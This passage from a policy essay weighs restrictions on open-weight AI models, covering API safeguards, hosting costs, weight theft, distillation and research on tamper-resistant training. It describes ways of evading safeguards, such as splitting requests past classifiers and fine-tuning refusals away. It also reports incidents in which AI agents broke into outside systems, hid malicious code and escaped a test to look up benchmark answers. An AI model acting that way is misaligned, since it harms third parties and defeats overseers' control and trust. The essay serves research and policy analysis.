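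Less restrictive measures exist. Sellers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and Frank would have Congress strengthen such biosecurity controls instead of suppressing open models. The AI Frontiers essay does not argue that everything should be published, and it allows for a duty, if necessary, on frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testing institutes and document why they decided to publish. This is close to what MacCarthy wants. The main difference is that when the results are ambiguous, the AI Frontiers principle lets the developer publish, while a stricter rule would make it wait.

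Buytaert argues that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, so ordinary fraud would not count. He wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but considered it "just a matter of time".

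The AI Frontiers essay dates from August 2025, when its claim that the best models gave criminals only "negligible advantages" was easier to defend. Lambert, who builds open models, now judges that GLM-5.3 has reached the level of hacking ability that made Mythos alarming. The essay's principle can still hold, since it allows for new evidence, but its conclusion that the evidence doesn't yet justify restrictions can't be assumed to hold in 2026.

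### When harm cannot be undone

The comparison with groceries leaves out the most important difference, which is that nobody can recall released weights, whereas the authorities can recall contaminated food and close the shop that sold it. For this reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should open a model in stages, as far as they have demonstrated its safety. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later.

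Delaying a model's release for testing is worthwhile if the expected harm avoided exceeds the benefits lost. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 million a month, and there is a 1 per cent chance that publishing it would lead to $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If six months of testing would reveal whether the danger is real, the delay is worth the $60 million in lost benefits. If the chance of harm is only half a per cent, the expected harm falls to $50 million and the developer should publish at once.

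Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how to handle uncertainty. AI Frontiers treats a shaky estimate of risk as a reason not to restrict release, while Özcan and colleagues treat a lack of proof of safety as a reason to hold back. The precautionary view is more persuasive when the possible harm is enormous and a few months of testing would provide useful information.

The argument for delaying release is much less persuasive when testing would settle nothing. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, so a demand for proof could turn a six-month delay into a permanent ban. If every new model faced even a short delay, open models would always be behind. Restricting weights could also concentrate power, and if that proved as hard to reverse as publishing a model, the restriction would carry an irreversible risk of its own. One brief delay for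 one dangerous model is unlikely to have that effect, but a standing rule against open models near the frontier might.

### Waiting for a smaller disaster

Scott Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he would rather wait for a first small disaster to prompt a ban than campaign for one now. He expects governments to act after such a disaster because of how they reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to COVID-19. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI planning to seize power, because it would hide its intentions until it could win.

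He points out that the median number of deaths on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state attackers is zero. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person in a way that could kill a whole population. He therefore expects the first AI-assisted attacks to kill very few people but still frighten the government into acting. He thinks campaigners who demanded a ban before then would lose to a strong industry coalition and waste the goodwill they need for other causes. He also thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough that their defenders deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

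The strongest objection Alexander raises to his own argument is that AI may improve too fast for any small attack to come before a large one. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get the public's attention.

October 2026 was an early test of the second reply, and it went badly for him. So many critical software flaws came to light that people began to call the month "Black October", and hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert describes the flood of disclosures as the moment the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Yet the measure American officials were discussing in November would have required companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. October may not be a fair test, since a flaw that engineers find and fix is not a disaster, but it suggests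 that people can disagree about whether the warning has come.

A government also has to know what caused the damage. Someone who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer, and the July letter's signers admit that modified models are hard to trace. After a serious attack, officials might not learn whether the attacker used an open model, a hosted one or no AI at all, but Alexander's theory depends on the public blaming open weights quickly and correctly.

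Delay also makes the problem of existing copies worse. If Congress took a year after the first attack to pass a ban, the public could by then have downloaded models a year more advanced. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, points out that biological knowledge will be as deadly in 2035 as it is today. Old hacking attacks, by contrast, stop working once people repair their software.

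Waiting is therefore a reasonable policy for most cybercrime but a poor one for biological weapons. Alexander's position allows for this distinction, since he doesn't object to good policies that happen to restrict open weights, as long as their supporters admit the side effect. Mandatory testing for biological abilities could be one such policy.

### The closed laboratories as the larger danger

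Some people who are very frightened of AI think the argument about open weights is a distraction. For danielms, the urgent danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable systems, which then do the same, until nobody can contain the result. Today's open models are not intelligent enough to begin this and can't work alone for long enough, and organisations outside the leading laboratories lack the computing power. danielms thinks that the closed companies' internal models are far ahead and that the gap is probably growing, so wants to stop frontier development. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause it.

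According to an Axios investigation summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release, and some are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would be close to the worst outcome for people who worry about concentrated power, because the companies would go on using AI that nobody outside could examine.

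Two recent proposals would make AI companies give the public access to their internal models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let laboratories use only publicly released models in their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build a successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Access through an API would satisfy both proposals, so neither requires anyone to publish weights.

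danielms may be right about which danger is greater without being right to leave open weights alone. The argument concerns runaway self-improvement, and a downloaded model could help with a pathogen without improving itself at all. The two policies would have unequal effects, though. A ban on open release would not slow the closed laboratories. A halt at the frontier would probably slow open models too, at least if their developers depend on copying the leaders.

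## Why securing an API does not secure a released model

Closed laboratories also feature in a different argument against a ban, which starts from their claim that they can sell access to very capable models without intolerable misuse. The argument runs:

1. A laboratory can stop dangerous misuse of its model through its API.
2. This shows that the laboratory knows how to protect a model.
3. A laboratory that knows how to protect a model can protect one whose weights it publishes.
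4. So there is no need to ban the publication of weights.

Some closed laboratories tell customers that their services are safe and tell lawmakers that similar models might be dangerous if released openly. These claims can both be true, because controlling access to a model doesn't make the model itself safe. A laboratory with a well-run API can control who sends requests, which requests the model answers and which answers reach the customer, but it gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

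### What protects a hosted model

Most of the protections around a hosted model run on servers, outside the weights. Identity checks are the simplest. A developer can ask for a payment card or proof of employment, or admit only organisations it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It can also close the account of anyone who breaks the rules, but someone who runs a private copy doesn't have an account.

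A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers for harmful content. It works because customers can't switch it off. A developer could publish its classifier along with the weights, and a careful business would probably use it, but a criminal would not. Hosted safeguards block a noticeable share of work. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's information page for its model of that name, reports how American models behaved on an in-house test of 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13, and the cyber safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 10. Since these were benchmark tasks, not attacks, the figures also show how often such safeguards get in the way of legitimate users.

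Someone can split a harmful project into a dozen questions that each look innocent to a classifier that checks one message at a time. A developer that keeps records and monitors across sessions can connect the questions, but only if they all go to that developer.

A developer that serves a model through an API can fix a flaw in its safeguards for every customer at once. If the fix fails, the developer can withdraw the model, as happened with two hosted Claude models in June 2026. The developer can do neither once people have their own copies of the model.

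Refusal training is the exception, because the behaviour it creates is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitoring, classifiers and user bans as measures that "require control over access to the model", and refusal training as often easy to reverse. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards hardly interfered.

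| Protection | Developer's API | Third-party host | Self-run copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Yes | If the host makes them | No |
| Classifiers | Yes | If the host runs them | Only if the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring across sessions | Yes | Only within that host's own service | No |
| Account bans | Yes, though people return under other names | Yes, but the user can go to another host | No |
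| Repairs after a flaw is found | Yes, for everyone at once | When the host installs them | Only if the user installs them |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Host by host | No |
| Refusal training | Yes, though some users get round it | Yes, unless someone has altered the weights | Until someone removes it |

### One request in three places

Suppose a man wants to break into a water company's network. He knows what software the company runs, and he asks a model to write an attack on it.

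He tries the developer's API first. A classifier blocks the request. He rewords it as coursework, then breaks it into smaller questions, and gets a few useful answers. The developer's monitoring software flags his account for repeatedly asking about the same obscure product, an employee reads the exchange, and the company closes the account. He can open another with a stolen card, but he has lost time and left a record that the police can ask for. If he found a wording that got past the classifier, the developer can block it for all its customers.

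Next he tries a third-party host that offers an open-weight model of similar ability. If the host screens requests and keeps records, much the same thing happens. If it doesn't, the only obstacle is the model's refusal training. A host can close his account, but it can't stop him from opening one with a competitor or see what he asks there. According to ModelIndex's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), 26 providers were selling access to Kimi K3 in early October.

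Finally he runs his own copy. He doesn't need to know how to remove the refusal training, because one person who does can share the altered weights with everyone else. Nobody reads his requests, and he can fail as often as he likes without risking an account. The model may still not be good enough to write a working attack, but in that case the water company is safe because the model lacks the ability, not because the laboratory secured its API.

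### What the argument gets right

Most people who use a very large open-weight model will buy access from a host rather than run it themselves, and hosts can apply nearly all the protections that developers can. Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access to a model are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, whether or not its weights are public. If every host did this well, publishing a model's weights would be much less dangerous as long as it remained impractical for people to run the model themselves.

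At present hosts can largely choose which safeguards to apply. NVIDIA, for example, offers Kimi K3 as a trial service and makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy it (NVIDIA, 2026). Moonshot could use its licence negotiations with large hosting businesses to demand screening, but smaller hosts don't have to negotiate. A host that screens heavily also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, unless the law holds both to the same duties.

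Some hosts also rent out private installations. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, sets up dedicated copies of Kimi K3 on at least eight chips. The company controls the machines and could shut a copy down, but a hospital might choose such a service so that nobody else reads its requests. A hosted service becomes more like a self-run copy as the host offers more privacy.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3 alone

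Hosts matter as much as they do because the largest models need expensive hardware. Moonshot published Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters mostly at 4 bits each, half the size of the one-byte format. The memory they need is

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is somewhat bigger. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) measured it at 1.56 terabytes. It is bigger partly because Moonshot kept some components at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so all its parameters have to stay in memory.

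That memory has to be on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Dividing 1.56 terabytes by the memory on each chip gives the smallest number of chips that could hold the weights. A working system needs more, partly because it also has to store the conversation the model is handling and partly because the model's calculations don't divide evenly among every number of chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of widely used software for running models, gives the practical minimum for Nvidia's newest chips. Hyperstack ran the model on an older type.

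| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips needed for the weights alone | Chips in a working system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |

Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, which would suit a business with many customers better than one person. Sixty-four B200s would cost about 25.6 million yuan (some $3.6 million), according to 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* [Don't think of deploying a big open model unless you can afford two Rolls-Royce Phantoms] (2026). A single user could manage with a system of eight B300s, but few lone criminals would spend the $550,000 to $650,000 that Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing* (2026) gives as its price.

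They can rent the machine instead of buying it. Thunder Compute found B300s at between $7.10 and $17.80 an hour each, so eight of them cost roughly $57 to $142 an hour. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, using spare capacity that the owner can reclaim at any time, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack rents out chips, so it has an incentive to make this look easy, but even at several times the price, an eight-hour day would cost a ransomware gang very little compared with what it hopes to steal. The gang would need an account with the company that owns the chips, which could check the gang's identity or end the rental but wouldn't normally see what it asked the model to do.

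A criminal may not need the biggest model either. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters and runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to 字母榜. Eight H200s cost about $32 to $87 an hour at Thunder Compute's prices. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model that AISI had tested by July 2026. Kimi K3, nearly four times the size, was well below the frontier at cyberattack. Size is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, although there is still a real limit for now on what home computers can run. According to 字母榜, versions of DeepSeek's older V3 that people compressed to fit on a gaming card gave poor answers and broke down after a few hundred words.

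Falling chip prices cannot be relied on to remove this limit soon. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the typical rent for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Only the oldest chips became cheaper. The cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen, however, because newer models do the same work with less computing. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model that came out five months later and performed about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks. Profit margins account for part of that difference, since AISI compared the companies' advertised prices, but they are unlikely to explain all of a more than fortyfold gap.

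The cost of a private copy also deters casual users more than the criminals whom screening is meant to stop. Someone who wants help with an essay will pay a host a few cents. The people willing to pay for a whole machine have a lot of work to do or a strong reason to keep it private, and they include hospitals and banks as well as criminals.

### Whether an API makes a model safe

An API's protections don't carry over to released weights, but keeping the weights private does not guarantee that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues take their evidence of AI-assisted attacks from AI companies, which know most about services whose requests they can see, so at least some of this misuse probably went through hosted models.

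This evidence is hard to interpret because a company can't count the misuse it failed to detect, and it has commercial reasons not to dwell on its failures. Hosts keep logs, but nobody has comparable records for self-run copies, so a comparison of known incidents would tend to make hosted models look worse than open ones.

Hosted safeguards also block legitimate users. Closed models refused to help with much of Hugging Face's investigation because their developers couldn't tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. Unless a developer has better information about its customers, stricter safeguards will turn away more defenders and looser ones will let in more criminals.

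### Stolen weights

An API offers no protection if someone steals the weights behind it. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights from a laboratory and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They also defined five security levels. A laboratory at Security Level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs, one at SL3 can resist organised cybercriminals and dishonest employees, and one at SL5 could withstand a state that had made it a top target.

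No leading laboratory appears to be at SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of it. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Laboratories don't publish this information, and they may have improved since. Even their plans were modest when AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the companies' promises, reviewed them. Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 security only for the stage when AI does nearly all AI research without people. Anthropic's standard at the time aimed to stop most attackers.

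Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run the model themselves, so everything in the last column of the table applies. The stolen model would probably also be more capable than anything on Hugging Face. But a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, whereas publication gives the model to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it.

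How much this matters depends on the threat. Amodei worries most about authoritarian states. Against them, the security of closed laboratories matters more than any rule about open weights, because a state that can steal a model doesn't need anyone to publish it. For the threat of a lone poisoner, theft matters mainly if the thief leaks or sells the weights.

### Copying through the API

A company can also use distillation to copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. According to Uren, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said in July that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to do this to American models on a large scale. Stan (2026) adds in *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* that Kratsios accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train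 its AI models".

Two people who know the subject well doubted that copying contributed as much to Kimi K3's quality as the accusation implied, though neither denied that Moonshot had done some. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that the model's performance couldn't "be explained away by distillation". Nathan Lambert, whose work on open models gives him an interest in that conclusion, thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

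Either answer is a problem for anyone who relies on closed access to contain dangerous abilities. If Kratsios is right, outputs from Anthropic's API helped build a model that anyone can now download, even though Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Truth on the Market observes that the conduct the government described was fraudulent use of an API and smuggled chips, so the failure Kratsios alleges is one of closed-model security and export controls. If Ball and Lambert are right, Moonshot came close to the frontier mostly through its own work, and better API security would have delayed it only a little.

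Safeguards on a hosted model may limit which capabilities leak to other models, because nobody can train a model on answers that the API refuses to give. This could explain why Kimi K3 was weak at cyberattack, though there are other possible explanations. The weakness didn't last. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while its successor K3.1 Pro, announced three months later, solved 81 per cent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the newer model's general improvement to a great deal of further training, as Lambert's view would predict. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

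### Closed models that left their tests

In several incidents in 2026, closed models did damage without any customer misusing them. One was the test in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems. A contractor's mistake had let the model reach the internet, and MacCarthy identifies the contractor as Irregular, a security company. Irregular's chief executive helped write the RAND report on protecting weights, which the company presents in *Securing AI Model Weights*, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the mistake. Meta had been selling access to the model for almost four weeks when it disclosed the breach on 5 August.

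Anthropic has disclosed more such cases than Meta. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. MacCarthy describes a separate incident, reported by AISI, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then tried to hide what it had done. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September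 2026) reports that Google has confirmed its models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Identity checks and account bans couldn't have prevented any of this, because they restrict customers, and developers or testers were running these models. A ban on open release wouldn't have prevented it either. Better isolation during tests would help, as would models that stop when they detect signs that a target is real.

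Open models can misbehave in the same way. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. When Anthropic finds such a failure in one of its own models, it can study the failure, retrain the model and replace it everywhere. But if K3 has a similar tendency, the tendency will persist in every copy whose owner doesn't install a better version.

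### Whether closed models lose their safeguards in the same way

MacCarthy is right that closed models can also lose safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation, but neither has the same effect as publishing the weights.

Fine-tuning a closed model through its API may weaken its refusal training, but the developer still controls the other six protections in the table. When people run their own copy of a model, the developer loses control of those six before anyone fine-tunes it.

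Distillation is the better example for MacCarthy, because it produces a separate model that the original developer can't monitor or withdraw. But making such a copy takes an existing model to train, a very large number of answers from the original and a lot of computing power. The man attacking the water company can't do that at scale, as Moonshot can. He could use the copy only if Moonshot published it, and he would then again be getting the model through a release of weights.

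MacCarthy's proposal to test open models doesn't depend on the comparison. If open models lose their safeguards far more easily than closed ones, the proposal is just as reasonable and, if anything, more urgent.

### What a good API record says about a ban

A laboratory's success in securing its API can even count against releasing the model. If the laboratory reports that the model will help with serious attacks when testers switch off the classifiers, and that the hosted service is safe because they stay on, that is a good reason not to publish the weights. Anyone with a copy could run the model without the classifiers. If the model can't help with serious attacks even with every safeguard off, the laboratory doesn't need to cite its API's safeguards, and the safety case for withholding the weights is weak.

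Publishing a model's weights spreads dangerous abilities more widely than the failures of closed models do. Theft, distillation and misuse through an API mostly spread them to organisations with unusual skill or money, or to customers whom a company can still cut off, whereas publication makes them available to everyone at once and permanently. The argument that publication makes little difference is stronger once another open-weight model of the same ability is in circulation, because a criminal refused by one company can then download that model instead.

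A developer that wants to publish a model with dangerous abilities therefore needs a safeguard in the weights that withstands attempts to remove it. Moonshot seems to have recognised this, since it removed hacking material from the training data before publishing K3.1 Pro, which it already offered through its own API.

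## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

Refusal training, the usual safeguard inside a model's weights, is weak. It makes the model less likely to answer dangerous questions but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Researchers have tried making that knowledge harder to access, never teaching it to the model, or confining it to a part of the model that the developer can delete before release. Their main experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3.

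### Why refusals come off easily

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes afterwards. According to a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), such later training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more training can bring the hidden ability back. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model the virology it learned in pretraining.

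EleutherAI's post on *Deep Ignorance* criticizes the habit of retrofitting open models with safeguards developed for API models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their guardrails removed.

Removing safeguards becomes more dangerous as models improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous abilities between the two versions grew with model size.

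Extra time before release doesn't necessarily make safeguards effective. In August 2026 Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The following month, Anthropic's researchers reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and Claude presumably had help from classifiers on Anthropic's servers, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models' refusal training. The results still suggest that Zhipu's two weeks of work didn't make GLM-5.3's safeguards robust.

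### Making the knowledge harder to reach

Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and tries to make that knowledge hard to recover. One of the strongest methods is circuit breaking. Researchers record the model's internal signals as it processes harmless and harmful examples, then train it so that the signals stay the same for the harmless examples but turn in an unrelated direction for the harmful ones. If this works, the model can't process a dangerous question properly, even if it doesn't refuse to answer. Some researchers add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the internal signals to provoke harmful answers and train the model to resist the disturbance.

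O'Brien and colleagues applied both methods to a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The protection worked about as well against cleverly worded prompts as never teaching the model the material, and the model lost little general ability. But the protection quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary text unrelated to biology, as a business might do for innocent reasons.

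In earlier studies, the best methods withstood at most a few hundred steps of hostile training, each a small adjustment to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, another well-known method, because it takes a lot of computing power and is hard to run reliably. Other researchers had found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

Unlearning, which is meant to erase a subject from a finished model, has the same difficulty. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Models are not organised in a way that lets anyone remove one subject cleanly.

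### Leaving the material out

It may be easier never to teach a model about a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering the training data in two stages. They first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, such as "pathogen", and about 92 per cent of documents passed without further checks. The researchers then ran a classifier on the flagged documents and removed those it labelled dangerous. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

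The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

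The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless data did not restore the knowledge.

Ten thousand steps is a big improvement on a few hundred, but it isn't much of an obstacle in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $140 to $370 at the rental prices Thunder Compute found. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps could probably manage thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text. WMDP's data and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.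 But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, so the protection this may offer hasn't been measured.

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it later. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, which is a reason to combine circuit breaking with filtering. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined further training with supplied documents.

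O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is convincing for a trained biologist but less so for a novice, who might need someone to explain the document, connect it with several others and say what to do when an experiment fails. Their test can't show whether a novice would need that help, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

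The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, because they thought a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the models' test scores, perhaps by making them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These were weak models by the standards of 2025, and the researchers had not trained them to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a small model. It is much weaker evidence about a large model that might work out some of the missing facts by reasoning for hours, or look them up on the internet.

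### Teaching it to a part that can be removed

Filtering also has a commercial drawback. A developer that leaves virology out of its training data has no virology model to sell to a vaccine laboratory. It could train a second model on data that includes virology, but for a frontier model that would be extremely expensive.

AE Studio and Anthropic have tried to get both models from one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It works like this:

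1. Before training, the researchers add a small group of extra artificial neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, it mostly learns in the normal way, though the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
3. When the model trains on virology, it uses its general weights and its virology module together to predict the text. The module always learns from the result, but the researchers often freeze the general weights so that they don't learn from it.
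4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and, ideally, most of the virology goes with it.

A company could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers and publish the version without the dangerous modules.

To measure how much knowledge remains, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. They compare each model with an ordinary model, called the baseline, that trained on everything:

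compute ratio = training steps the baseline needed to predict a subject equally well ÷ steps in the baseline's whole training run

A ratio of 0.6 means the altered model predicts text on the subject as well as the baseline did 60 per cent of the way through training. Ideally the ratio would be near 1 for permitted subjects and near 0 for forbidden ones.

The researchers started with a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics. GRAM's ratio averaged 0.95 for the special topics they kept, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. When they removed the topic of deadlines, its ratio fell to 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. Both methods left the model far from completely ignorant of deadlines, because predicting a story about a deadline depends in large part on knowing ordinary English.

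In a larger test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to the baseline's. One training run produced 16 possible combinations of subjects, but the layers that GRAM modifies needed up to 10 per cent more active parameters. GRAM also coped better with incomplete labels, which could matter a lot in practice because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. When the researchers hid half the labels marking dangerous text, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

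There is less evidence on tampering. The researchers tried to retrain the models on about 0.5 million tokens per subject, about 600 times fewer than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, although their models were also smaller. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. As AE Studio's chief executive says in its press release, the removal held "even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in". However, the researchers describe these attackers as limited and expect that someone with more data or computing power could train some of the knowledge even into filtered models.

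GRAM became relatively more effective as the researchers increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger models fell further behind their baselines on the deleted subjects and were harder to retrain. However, Roland and colleagues found that larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms, which is what a regulator worried about weapons would care about.

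Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. GRAM hasn't been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be," according to its summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

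### Why hacking is harder to remove

Filtering training data works well for precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, such as how a particular virus mutates. A model that hasn't been trained on those documents can't easily infer their contents from unrelated text. Filtering works less well on general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need specialised knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request.

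Hacking takes both specialised knowledge and general skill. A developer can remove articles about known attacks from the training data, but finding a new flaw in a program mainly requires understanding what the program does, and programmers need the same understanding to fix bugs. A model that is good at debugging will probably be some use for hacking even if it was never trained on a security paper.

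OpenAI found signs of this when it tried to make its open model gpt-oss as good at hacking as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Developers are working to fix these same weaknesses for customers who have no interest in hacking.

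GRAM's cybersecurity results don't refute this. The researchers' cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers, while ordinary code went into the general data. They showed they could isolate what the model learned from the papers, but not that the remaining model would be bad at hacking. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, but it faces the same difficulty because it still wants to sell a model that programs well. Anthropic accepts that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

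### Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

If a developer can't rely on its safeguards, it can at least find out how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good equipment and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then trained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, as this attacker might, using OpenAI's best training methods.

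Their extra training nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests while preserving the model's general abilities. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, on biology, with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

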